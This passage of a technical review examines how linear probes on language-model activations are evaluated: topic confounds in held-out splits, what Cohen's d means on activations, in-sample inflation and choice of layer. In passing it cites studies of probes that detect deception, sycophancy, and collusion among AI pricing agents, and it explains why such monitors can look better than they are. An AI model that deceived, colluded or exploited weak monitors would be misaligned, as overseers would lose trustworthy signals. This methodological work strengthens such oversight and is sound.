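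Probe scores for the five models in that comparison fell by 4.5 points on average. Scores on names that the probe had already seen also fell by about 3.5 points, so new names explain only a small part of the drop. The probe had evidently learned to classify the familiar names partly from the surrounding text, which changes with the topic.

Waldis and colleagues then tried to remove information about topic vocabulary from the vectors. They measured how strongly each word is tied to one topic by comparing its odds of appearing there with its odds of appearing elsewhere. "Uranium" and "cloning" score high, whereas "some" and "like" do not. They trained a linear model to predict this score from a word's vector, projected out the directions it used, and trained new probes on what was left.

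Removing this information sharply lowered the scores of RoBERTa and GloVe and narrowed the gap between their scores on the two splits. ALBERT, BART and BERT depended on it less. Yet BART had the largest stance drop of the eight models, so this test does not predict which models will do badly on new topics. A likely reason is that the removed property is only how topical a word is, while a stance probe could also rely on which topic the word belongs to or which side of the debate uses it.

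In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) used a different method to study how much probing tasks depend on topic. Their tasks for BERT and RoBERTa range from predicting sentence length to recognising idioms. In the idiom task, a probe has to tell whether a phrase such as "blow their own trumpet" is used figuratively or literally. They found that the intermediate layers encode both topic and other information, but that the models' success with idioms depends mainly on topic. This is plausible, since real trumpets tend to appear in texts about music.

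They also found that the tasks least sensitive to topic tended to be hard for BERT and RoBERTa. If this holds more widely, a high probe score is a reason to check whether the probe relies on topic, because topic often helps with easy tasks. They describe their results as initial, and both models are much smaller than current ones.

### Forty-eight political prompts

Frank reports probe scores that stay high on new topics. The study tests whether nine open models from five companies recognise subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The 24 sensitive prompts fall into six categories: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, COVID, and Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. Each sensitive prompt has a matching control prompt unrelated to the party.

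In all nine models, a linear probe separated the two groups of prompts perfectly on its training data, at every layer tested. Shuffled labels gave the same result. Comparisons of food with technology, science with history, and geography with music also gave the same result in Qwen3-8B, with only 16 prompts per comparison. Frank therefore does not treat the perfect training score as evidence of anything special about politics.

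The more informative test holds out each of the six categories in turn, training the probe on the other five and their controls. For eight of the models, the average scores over the six folds, at each model's best layer, were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out categories | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% |
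| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | Xinjiang, 88% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Tiananmen, 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | Xinjiang, 75% |

These percentages are based on very few prompts. Frank reports test folds of two to eight prompts, but the category sizes in that description add up to 24 prompts, not 48. An accuracy of 94% is also impossible with eight prompts, whereas 15 correct out of 16 rounds to 94%. The folds probably held between four and 16 prompts. If so, scores from 93.8% to 100% differ by at most four wrong answers out of 48.

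Differences between models are therefore weak evidence. GLM-Z1 is GLM-4 with extra training in reasoning, and Frank takes its higher score as a sign that this training sharpens the encoding. But the two differ on only four prompts, all of which GLM-Z1 got right and GLM-4 got wrong. If both were equally good, all four would still fall in the same direction one time in eight.

Frank also reports zero-width bootstrap confidence intervals for the three models with perfect scores. Any bootstrap would give this result, because every resample of 48 correct answers is also 100% correct. For new categories, the relevant sample size is six. A probe that worked on only 61% of all possible categories would still succeed on six random ones about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on six categories is compatible with failure on many others.

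#### The best layer and the average layer

Frank tested about 12 layers per model and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the held-out categories. Frank therefore used the same test results to choose the layer and to score it. To check how much this mattered, Frank also averaged the accuracy over a fixed band of layers, from 40% to 75% of the model's depth.

For six of the eight models, the average score over the band was within 6 points of the best layer's score. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the band averaged 96.7% and the best layer scored 97.9%. The gap was about 16 points in the other two models. GLM-4 averaged 78.8% over the band and scored 94.8% at its best layer, and Phi-4-mini averaged 83.3% and scored 99.0%.

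These gaps of about 16 points partly reflect selection bias, since the best of 12 scores is partly due to luck. They also reflect real differences between layers, because some carry more usable information than others and the band average includes the poor ones. Frank attributes the gaps to the best layers of these two models lying very late, beyond the band. That is true of Phi-4-mini, whose best layer is 30 of 32, but GLM-4's best layer is 12 of 40, which comes before the band. For a model that hasn't been probed, the band average is the more cautious guide because it doesn't require knowing the best layer in advance.

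Which categories the probe does poorly on also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 100% on Tiananmen and COVID by layer 3, but only 62.5% on Tibet at layers 6 to 9. An average over categories at one layer can hide a low score on one of them.

#### Do these scores show a general concept?

Frank argues that a probe that trains on five categories and classifies the sixth must have found a general concept of political sensitivity. Part of the evidence is a shuffled-label check, in which cross-validation scores stayed at chance with shuffled labels but were 73% to 100% with the true labels.

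But this check used stratified folds, which keep the proportion of sensitive prompts equal but don't separate the categories, so prompts about Tibet could appear in both the training and test data. The check shows that a probe can't predict random labels on new prompts, which would be true even if it had learned a separate rule for each category. It doesn't show what score to expect by chance when a whole category is missing from training.

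A better check would keep the categories as folds and swap the labels of whole categories. In one run, the Tibet and Hong Kong prompts would count as controls and their controls as sensitive. If the categories share a direction, the true labels should give much higher accuracy than the swapped ones. Six categories allow 64 labelings, and reversing every label in a labeling leaves its accuracy unchanged. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03, which would be only moderately strong evidence.

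We also can't tell from the scores how much accuracy was lost by holding out categories. The lowest score on the stratified split, 73%, is well below the lowest on the category split. This might be because the scores come from different layers. It could also be the effect described earlier for Yen's probe, since a stratified split can put a sensitive prompt in the training data and its matching control in the test data.

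Even so, at least 44 of 48 correct answers on unseen categories is far too many for guessing, so the probes had clearly detected something that the categories share. That may be something simpler than political sensitivity. All six categories concern China and its government, and the controls were chosen to be about something else, so a probe that detects whether a prompt is about the Chinese state would do well in every fold. Adding harmless prompts about Chinese ministries or provinces as controls would help to distinguish the two explanations.

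### Studies in which grouping changed little

Three studies from 2026 found almost no difference between ordinary and grouped evaluation. None of them fully grouped by topic, so their null results are limited evidence about the effect of holding out whole topics.

Grouping by problem hardly changed the AUROC in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, the study of planted errors. Its 500 problems come from only 12 templates, about 42 problems each, so holding out a problem leaves many others in the training data that differ from it mainly in their numbers. The result rules out memorisation of individual problems, but a probe could still use patterns specific to the templates.

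Another test in the same study comes closer to a topic split. The study uses five types of error, such as adding one to the right answer, multiplying it by ten or using the wrong unit. The researchers trained the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type in all five models, so the probe was not simply learning what each type of error looks like.

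Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied whether models follow their own written reasoning. They inserted an error into one step of a correct solution and made the model continue from there. They then trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to predict whether the model ignored the error, corrected it explicitly or carried it through to a wrong answer. Keeping all continuations of a question in the same fold changed the probes' accuracy by less than 2 points.

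The questions came from three collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and hard reasoning puzzles. The model carried the error through in 3.9% of the mathematics cases and 40.9% of the puzzles. Across 29 subjects in the general knowledge collection, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. A probe that detected only the subject would therefore predict the outcome with some success. Holding out questions doesn't remove this cue, because other questions on the same subject remain in the training data. Holding out whole subjects would have tested whether the probe relied on it.

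In this study, the choice of labels affected probe accuracy much more than the grouping did. Jia and Mu first labelled the continuations with a keyword rule, and the probe reached 99.9% accuracy. When they replaced the rule with a language model's judgements, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%. The keyword rule had tied the labels to the way the error was inserted, which the probe could detect easily. A grouped split does not prevent this, because the same kinds of error appear in both the training and test questions.

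In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined probes that detect whether a scenario breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their main probe is a difference-of-means direction in Llama-3.2-1B, fitted separately in each of 20 regulatory domains. In 68% of the test cases, the rule also appears in the training data. When they scored only the cases with unseen rules, without retraining the probe, the average AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.962.

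The AUROC for the fundamental rights domain fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 of the domain's cases had unseen rules, 18 of them violations, so the standard error is about 0.09 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.91. This domain also had the worst result of the 19, and one bad result among 19 small samples is not surprising. The drop may be real, but there is too little data to establish it. Eight other domains had 30 or fewer cases with unseen rules, and all scored 1.0.

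New rules made little difference overall because the probe relied on the scenario and made almost no use of the rule. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every text and refitted the probe, the average AUROC rose by 0.003. Holding out a group can lower the score only if the probe relied on something that the group's members share, so the null result for rules doesn't show how the probe would do on unfamiliar kinds of scenario.

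### What predicts the size of the drop?

A small model brings the main factors together. Suppose the concept adds the same vector g to every positive activation and subtracts it from every negative one. Each topic k also has its own cue c_k, which behaves in the same way but only within that topic:

x = g + c_k + noise for positive examples, x = −g − c_k + noise for negative ones

With K training topics of equal size and enough examples to average out the noise, the difference-of-means direction is proportional to

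v = g + (c₁ + … + c_K) / K

Assume that the cues all have the same length |c| and are perpendicular to g and to each other. A positive example from a training topic then has an average score of |g|² + |c|²/K. For a new topic with cue c_new, the average is

|g|² + c_new · (c₁ + … + c_K) / K

The last term is zero if the new cue is unrelated to the old ones. The drop then comes entirely from losing |c|²/K, which is large when topic cues are strong and small when there are many topics. If the new cue resembles one of the old ones, the drop is smaller.

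The table gives the AUROC within a topic when g has length 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 in every direction. In the last row, the new cue has a cosine of 0.8 with the cue of one training topic.

| Setting | New examples, training topics | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 topics, strong cues (length 2) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 4 topics, weak cues (length 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
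| 40 topics, strong cues | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 4 topics, strong cues, one close to the new topic | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The concept is equally strong in all four rows, yet the score on familiar topics ranges from 0.83 to 0.91. Adding topics lowers that score and raises the score on new topics, because the probe then gains little from any single topic's cue. Real cues won't be exactly perpendicular, and logistic regression can combine them more efficiently than a difference of means, so logistic regression may show larger drops.

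The results on arguments fit the first two rows. The score for stance, which depends heavily on the topic's vocabulary, fell by 11 points, while the score for part of speech, which depends little on it, hardly changed. There is less evidence on the effect of the number of topics, because none of these studies varied only that number. The closest parallel is still the activity data from Saeb and colleagues, where the error on new people fell sharply as the number of people grew.

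Sadhu and colleagues show the effect of distance most clearly. They collected 11 datasets in two families, four on compliance with rules and seven on safety topics such as toxic or harmful messages. They then built directions from data at increasing distances from the test set. These are the average AUROCs, with the first two rows calculated from their scores for each dataset.

| Source of the direction | Tested on compliance | Tested on safety |
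|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| All the other datasets, from both families | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Only datasets from the other family | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Random directions that went through the same selection procedure averaged 0.557 in the test with one dataset left out, so the bottom row shows no useful transfer on average. Directions built from safety data pointed the wrong way on compliance questions about finance (0.294) and law (0.314), but scored 0.784 on the largest compliance collection.

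All of these tests hold something out, but a probe could pass one and fail another. A paper that reports accuracy on held-out topics therefore also needs to describe how different those topics are from the training topics. In Frank's data, a probe tested on Tibet has been trained on prompts about Xinjiang and Hong Kong, which are closely related topics. Subjects that are politically sensitive in Turkey or Thailand would be a much harder test, and would better show whether the probe detects political sensitivity in general.

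## What does Cohen's d measure when it is computed on activations?

To choose a layer, a researcher needs a measure of how far apart the two classes are at each one. Accuracy and AUROC can serve as this measure, but neither can exceed 1. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies reasoning and memorization, the difference-of-means direction in a 28-layer model started at an AUROC of about 0.992 and reached 1.0 from about layer 18 onward, so AUROC can't rank the last third of the layers.

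Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and it has no upper limit. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that dividing by the spread lets psychologists compare effects measured on different scales. Computing d on activations raises a problem that psychologists rarely face. If the same examples are used to choose the direction and to compute the scores along it, d can be very large even when the classes do not differ at all.

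### From activations to d

The computation has four steps.

1. Fix a direction v, usually the difference of means or the weights of a logistic regression.

2. Project each activation onto it, which gives one score per example: v·x.

3. Subtract the average score of the negative examples, m₋, from that of the positive ones, m₊.

4. Divide by the pooled standard deviation s, which combines the spreads within the two classes:

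s = √( ((n₊ − 1)s₊² + (n₋ − 1)s₋²) / (n₊ + n₋ − 2) ), d = (m₊ − m₋) / s

Suppose three positive examples score 4, 6 and 8, and three negative ones score 1, 3 and 5. The averages are 6 and 3 and both standard deviations are 2, so d is (6 − 3) / 2 = 1.5. Doubling the length of v doubles both the difference between the averages and the standard deviations, so d stays the same. This makes d comparable between layers whose activations have very different lengths.

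The value of d depends on which direction the researcher picks. For example, the difference-of-means and probe-weight directions would give different values of d. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, these two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 across layers (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which applies d to the outputs of a probe, gives a formula for its standard error:

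SE = √( (n₊ + n₋) / (n₊n₋) + d² / (2(n₊ + n₋)) )

With 100 examples per class and d = 2.20, the standard error is 0.18 and the 95% interval runs from 1.85 to 2.55. The standard error formula assumes that the examples are independent and were not used to find the direction. Statements on the same topic are not independent, so a bootstrap over topics is safer.

### The paired version

Contrast pairs allow a second calculation, in which the researcher subtracts the score of each negative text from that of its positive partner and divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The result is usually written d_z. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise ratio for changes and as entirely appropriate for that purpose.

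The two versions can differ greatly. If both classes have the same standard deviation and the scores within pairs have correlation r, then

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

d and d_z are equal when the correlation between paired values, r, is 0.5. Two versions of a sentence that differ in one word share almost everything else, so r can be close to 1. At r = 0.98, d_z is five times d.

Suppose d is 0.5 and d_z is 2.5. If the differences within pairs are normally distributed, the positive text scores higher than its own partner in 99% of pairs. But a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one only 64% of the time. A monitor that reads one text at a time has no partner to compare it with, so only the 64% figure reflects how well it would do. A paper that reports "Cohen's d" for contrast pairs should therefore specify which version it used.

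### Converting d to AUROC and accuracy

If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation s, d determines the AUROC. Take a random positive score and subtract a random negative one. The difference has mean m₊ − m₋ and variance s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The positive example scores higher when this difference is above zero, which gives

AUROC = Φ( (m₊ − m₋) / (s√2) ) = Φ(d/√2)

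where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed psychological data, uses the same conversion.

If the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, each average lies d/2 standard deviations from it. The share of each class on the correct side is then Φ(d/2), which is also the accuracy. For d = 2.20, the AUROC is Φ(1.56) ≈ 0.94 and the accuracy is Φ(1.10) ≈ 0.86.

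| d | AUROC | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2.2 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 5.0 | 0.9998 | 0.994 |

An increase in d from 3 to 5 looks large but adds only 6 points of accuracy. Because d has no upper limit, layers can differ a lot in d and hardly at all in how well they classify.

Converting d to AUROC can fail badly when scores are not normal. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, warns that extreme values can dominate d in small samples. For example, if each class has 100 examples with a standard deviation of 1 and d = 2, moving one positive example to 50 standard deviations above the others lowers d to about 0.7, because the outlier increases the standard deviation far more than the mean. The probe still classifies that example correctly, and the AUROC hardly changes.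 Computing AUROC directly is therefore worthwhile, as is looking at a histogram of the scores when the result disagrees with the value converted from d.

### Why "small", "medium" and "large" do not carry over

Cohen suggested calling values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary even in psychology and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. For a probe, a "large" effect of 0.8 means 66% accuracy, which few researchers would find impressive.

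The standard deviation in the denominator of d also depends on how the researcher wrote the texts. A hundred prompts from one template produce similar activations and a small standard deviation, so a modest difference in means gives a large d. The same difference would give a smaller d if the texts were more varied.

A psychologist usually decides what to measure before collecting the data, whereas a probing researcher uses the labels to find a direction that separates the classes. A value of d that would be strong evidence in psychology can therefore be worthless in probing.

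*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) computes d for single neurons, without fitting a direction, and uses a cut-off of 1.0 to find neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless queries. With 100 queries per class, the d of a neuron unrelated to harmfulness would have a standard error of 0.14. A value of 1.0 is seven standard errors from zero, so chance would almost never produce it, even among a million neurons. But chance can easily produce a d of 1.0 for a fitted direction scored on its own training examples.

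### How large is d when there is nothing to find?

The next formula follows from simple assumptions. Suppose each class has n examples, and each activation has p independent, normally distributed dimensions with variance σ². Both classes have the same distribution, so the true difference between them is zero.

The two class averages still differ by chance. In each dimension, an average over n examples has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two averages has variance 2σ²/n. Adding up the squares over p dimensions gives the length of the difference-of-means vector:

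|v|² ≈ 2pσ²/n

The projected averages differ by exactly |v| when v is rescaled to length 1. The spread of each class along v is still about σ, because for normal data the deviations from an average are independent of the average itself. Dividing one by the other gives

in-sample d ≈ √(2p/n)

For p = 4,096 and n = 100, this is about 9. The value is large because each example is part of the average that defines the direction v. A positive example pulls v slightly towards itself and a negative one pushes it slightly away, and over 4,096 dimensions these small effects add up to a wide gap between the classes.

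The closest published result is in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013), which shows that the gap between the projected averages equals the length of v. Its analysis of the t-statistic is consistent with the formula, though the paper does not state it. In one example, the paper projects two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution onto a direction fitted by a linear classifier, and the samples look very well separated. For a difference-of-means direction in this example, the formula gives an in-sample d of 6.3.

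Other fitting methods can inflate in-sample d even more. *High dimensionality* (2019) discusses data piling, in which all the projections land on two values, one for each class. The 48 equations for Frank's prompts define such a direction. In-sample d is then infinite because the spread within each class is zero.

Hedges' g, a standard correction for small samples, does not solve this. It multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4(n₊ + n₋) − 9), which corrects a slight bias that exists even when the direction is fixed in advance. With 100 examples per class, it lowers a d of 9.05 only to 9.02.

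### Effective dimension

Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Write Σ for the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of all dimensions and their covariances. The average squared length of v is then 2·tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. Chance differences between the averages are largest where the variance is largest, so v tends to point that way, and the variance of the scores along it is about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ). The formula becomes

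in-sample d ≈ √(2k/n), with k = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The number k is the effective dimension. It equals p when all dimensions are independent and equally variable, and it falls towards 1 as a single direction accounts for more of the variance. If 4,095 dimensions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 1,000, k is only about 26.

A low effective dimension reduces the inflation but rarely removes it. With an effective dimension of k = 50 and no signal, in-sample d is 1 with 100 examples per class and 2 with 24. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) builds a direction at each layer of a model from 50 collusive and 50 competitive examples. If the scores also came from these 100 examples, noise alone would give a d of about 1.4 at the same effective dimension.

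### Why held-out d is different

Suppose now that the classes do differ, and that a perfectly estimated difference-of-means direction would have a d of D. If a layer spreads its variance equally over k dimensions, the same reasoning gives

in-sample d ≈ √(D² + 2k/n), held-out d ≈ D² / √(D² + 2k/n)

Held-out d is computed from the scores of new examples along the direction fitted on the training examples. On average, the chance part of v adds nothing to the gap between the two classes' mean scores. When D is zero, held-out d is therefore zero on average and negative about half the time. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this property when it projects held-out patients' activations onto a direction fitted on other patients. If that direction consists only of noise, the AUROC should be near 0.5.

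With D = 2.20, k = 4,096 and n = 100, in-sample d is 9.3, barely above the 9.05 that pure noise gives, and held-out d is 0.52. The ideal direction would have an AUROC of 0.94, but the fitted direction has only 0.64 because it is mostly noise. Held-out d therefore measures how good the fitted probe is and can understate how well the layer separates the classes.

In-sample d can also rank layers in the wrong order. The table shows the results of the two formulas for three hypothetical layers, again with 100 examples per class.

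| Layer | Effective dimension | D | In-sample d | Held-out d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 400 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

Layer A contains no signal, yet its in-sample d is higher than layer B's. Layers B and C have the same true separation, but the direction is harder to estimate in C. With 100 examples per class, B is the better layer for this probe. With 1,000 per class, the held-out d is 1.5 in B and 1.3 in C, so the choice matters less.

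As with accuracy, the held-out examples have to come from new topics if the claim is about new topics.

Researchers can also check how stable a direction is. In the clinical study, they fit the direction separately on two halves of the training patients and compute the cosine similarity between the results. Under the formulas' assumptions, the similarity would be about 0.53 for layer B and 0.12 for layer C. Some datasets give much more stable directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that directions fitted on 5 to 30 training examples varied widely, whereas directions fitted on 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99. Some of that agreement arises because samples of that size overlap when drawn from datasets of 1,000, but in-sample inflation is probably still small in those data.

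#### Shuffling the labels

When there are too few examples to hold any out, a permutation test shows how much of an in-sample value could be due to noise. Wei and colleagues shuffle the labels, fit a new direction to the shuffled labels, project the data onto it and recompute the statistic. Refitting is essential because the inflation comes from fitting the direction. In their example with 1,000 dimensions, the shuffled labels gave about as much separation as the original ones, so the apparent difference between the samples was not significant.

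They also found that the choice of statistic matters. In another example, the two distributions had the same mean, but one had heavier tails and therefore more spread. The difference between the projected means was no larger than after shuffling, but the t-statistic was significantly larger. For classes of equal size, d is the t-statistic multiplied by a constant, so d would also be significantly larger.

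A significant in-sample d may mean that the classes differ only in spread. A widely scattered example has a longer vector, so it pulls the fitted direction further towards itself. Shuffling the labels mixes widely and narrowly scattered examples in each group, and these land at different distances along the direction. This increases the spread within the groups and lowers the shuffled d. Using the gap between the class averages instead of d avoids this problem when the data are normal and the classes are the same size.

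### Related measures

Several other measures compare the distance between classes with the spread within them. Here δ is the difference between the two class means, and S_B and S_W are the between-class and within-class covariance matrices.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| d or d′ along a direction | (m₊ − m₋) / s | Any separation in other directions |
| Fisher ratio by layer | tr(S_B) / tr(S_W) | The directions in which the classes spread |
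| Scaled centroid distance | \|δ\| / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)) | The directions in which the classes spread |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) | Differences in spread between the classes |

The discriminability index d′ comes from signal detection theory and equals Cohen's d when both classes have the same standard deviation. Braun and colleagues computed it on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, using activations from layer 13 of Llama-2-7B. They rescaled the scores to put the class averages at +1 and −1, so a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class gives a d′ of 4. Steering, which changes the model's answers by adding the direction to its activations, was also easier on datasets with a higher d′.

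Fisher's original criterion is to choose the direction w that maximises (w·δ)²/(wᵀΣw), which for two classes is the square of d along w. Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *EMOTION2SKILL*, compare layers with a simpler ratio, the total variance between 27 emotions divided by the total variance within them. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, divides the distance between two class averages by the total spread within the classes. With two classes of equal size, the ratio from Lin and colleagues is a quarter of the square of Henry's measure, so both rank layers in the same order.

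One advantage of these two measures over in-sample d is that noise doesn't systematically raise them more in layers with a high effective dimension. Without any signal, the scaled centroid distance is about √(2/n), or 0.14 for 100 examples per class, regardless of the effective dimension.

These measures count all spread equally, including spread that does not make the classes harder to separate. Henry acknowledges that two layers with the same value can differ in separability, and that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the total variance in residual streams. Lin and colleagues justify their ratio by assuming that the variance within classes is about the same in every direction. They report that the covariance matrix at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B deviates from this by less than 12%. But a deviation that small implies that the effective dimension is more than 98% of the full dimension, which is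 hard to reconcile with a few dimensions dominating the variance. They may have measured the deviation after projecting the activations onto their 27 emotion directions.

#### A few dimensions with very large variance

If two classes of activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by 2.2 in only one dimension, then Cohen's d along the ideal direction and the Mahalanobis distance are both 2.2, but the scaled centroid distance is 0.034.

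Raising the standard deviation of three other dimensions to 63 leaves the classes exactly as separable as before and changes neither the ideal d nor the Mahalanobis distance. But it halves the scaled centroid distance, to 0.017, and reduces the Fisher ratio to a quarter of its earlier value.

A fitted difference-of-means direction is affected most. With 100 examples per class, chance differences between the class means in each of the three noisy dimensions have a standard deviation of 8.9, four times the real difference. The direction therefore points largely along those dimensions, and held-out d falls from 0.52 to nearly zero. Rescaling every dimension to a standard deviation of 1, using only the training examples, restores d. This works less well when the large variance lies along a combination of many dimensions, because rescaling them one at a time doesn't remove their correlations.

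Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. It equals the largest d along any direction, which occurs along Σ⁻¹δ. Σ is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions. With 200 examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Researchers can use shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix, but the result then depends on how much they blend. Henry avoids Mahalanobis distance for this reason.

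Cohen's d is also inflated when it is computed in-sample. Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they measure distances between patterns of neural activity. *Representational models* explains that squaring and summing the noise makes the estimated distance too large on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that the bias varies when some conditions are noisier than others, so distances can appear to differ when they do not. Comparisons between layers with different effective dimensions have the same problem.

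Their remedy is to estimate the difference vector twice, from independent parts of the data, and to multiply the two estimates:

cross-validated squared distance = δ̂₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ̂₂

The errors in δ̂₁ and δ̂₂ are unrelated, so they cancel on average. As *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* notes, the estimate is distributed symmetrically around zero when the true distance is zero. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* leaves out one scanning run at a time, fits the direction on the others and measures the distance on the run left out. A probing study could do the same with topics, as long as it also estimates Σ without the held-out topic.

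## Does the layer with the largest effect size make the best probe?

The layer with the largest effect size does not always make the best probe. Cohen's d measures how well one direction separates the classes at a given layer, but a trained probe may find a better direction, possibly at a different layer. In one 2026 study, d peaked halfway through the model, while the probe kept improving almost to the end. The best layer for detecting a concept can also be a poor one for steering.

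### How researchers choose a layer

The simplest rule is to compute the effect size d at every layer and choose the layer where it is highest. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* comes close to this. It has a 28-layer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, set prices in a simulated market, and compares the model's reasoning in rounds that raised later profits with its reasoning in rounds that lowered them. The appendix reports the highest d in layers 12 to 22. The researchers chose layer 18, partly because steering worked well there. However, the main text is inconsistent with the appendix, because it describes separation as high in the first and last layers.

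A variance ratio like the one Lin and colleagues used for emotions can replace d. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used such a ratio to compare layers for true and false statements.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, kept a range of layers instead of only the peak layer. They asked models multiple-choice questions worded to request either the correct options or the incorrect ones, and added an extra token with no trained meaning to the end of each prompt. To measure how much the wording changed that token's activation at each layer, they computed the paired version of d on short runs of neighbouring dimensions and averaged the highest values. They kept every layer whose average reached 80% of the maximum, which gave layers 11–20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 21–40 of 40 in GLM-4-9B. They chose 80% because the layers above that threshold were also those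 where the two wordings looked most distinct in a principal component plot.

A range of layers is easier to defend than a single layer. Gao and colleagues later repeated the measurement for Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 questions and 500 bootstrap resamples. Along the mean-difference direction, the ten highest-scoring layers were 11 to 20, with layer 12 first. Along a random direction, layer 19 came first and layer 12 sixth. The mean-difference scores of the top ten layers differed by less than 0.10, while their confidence intervals were 0.15 to 0.21 wide. The results therefore support layers 11 to 20 as a range but don't show which layer within it is best.

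Other researchers choose the layer by the probe's own score. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out part of each probe's training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a similar rule with cross-validation on Llama-3.1-8B, which gave layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. They chose each layer with a difference-of-means probe and then used the same layer for logistic regression, which they acknowledge slightly favours the difference-of-means probe.

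Fixing the depth in advance, as Kramár and colleagues did, avoids a search, but the right depth may differ between models. For high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio chose a layer 62.5% of the way through their model. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), whose training data they reused, chose layer 31 of 80 in a larger model, or 39%. Part of the difference may come from the selection rule, since McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by the accuracy of a logistic regression probe.

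A probe can also take several layers as input, so the choice of any single layer matters less. But it then needs many more weights, which makes it even easier to fit random labels. All 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B together give 131,072 numbers per token.

| Study | Rule | Layers chosen | Data used for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collusion Risks* | High d, plus steering results | 18 of 28 | 100 examples, with no held-out split described for d |
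| Gao and colleagues | At least 80% of the highest separation score | 11–20 of 28; 21–40 of 40 | 50 training questions, separate from the test questions |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC | 18–34 of 80 for eight of ten probes | Held-out part of each probe's training data |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC | 12, 19 and 20 of 32 | Training data, separate from the test datasets |

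### Why d and probe accuracy can peak at different layers

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed both measures at every layer of four small models. They used 400 social media posts from one collection and 600 from another, and half of the posts were about self-harm. They scored logistic regression probes by five-fold cross-validation and computed d along the difference-of-means direction. They describe no held-out split for d, so they probably used the same posts to find the direction and to compute d.

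On the 600 posts, d for Llama 3.2-3B peaked at 2.20 in layer 14 of 28. The probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27, where it reached 0.972 and d was 2.08.

The peak in d is weak evidence that layer 14 separates the classes better. With 300 posts per class, a d of 2.20 has a standard error of about 0.10, although using the same posts at both layers makes the comparison somewhat more precise. In-sample inflation could also explain the difference if the effective dimension were about 77 higher at layer 14, since the formula in the previous section would then give both layers the same true separation. The question is why the probe did better at the later layer when d was about the same at both.

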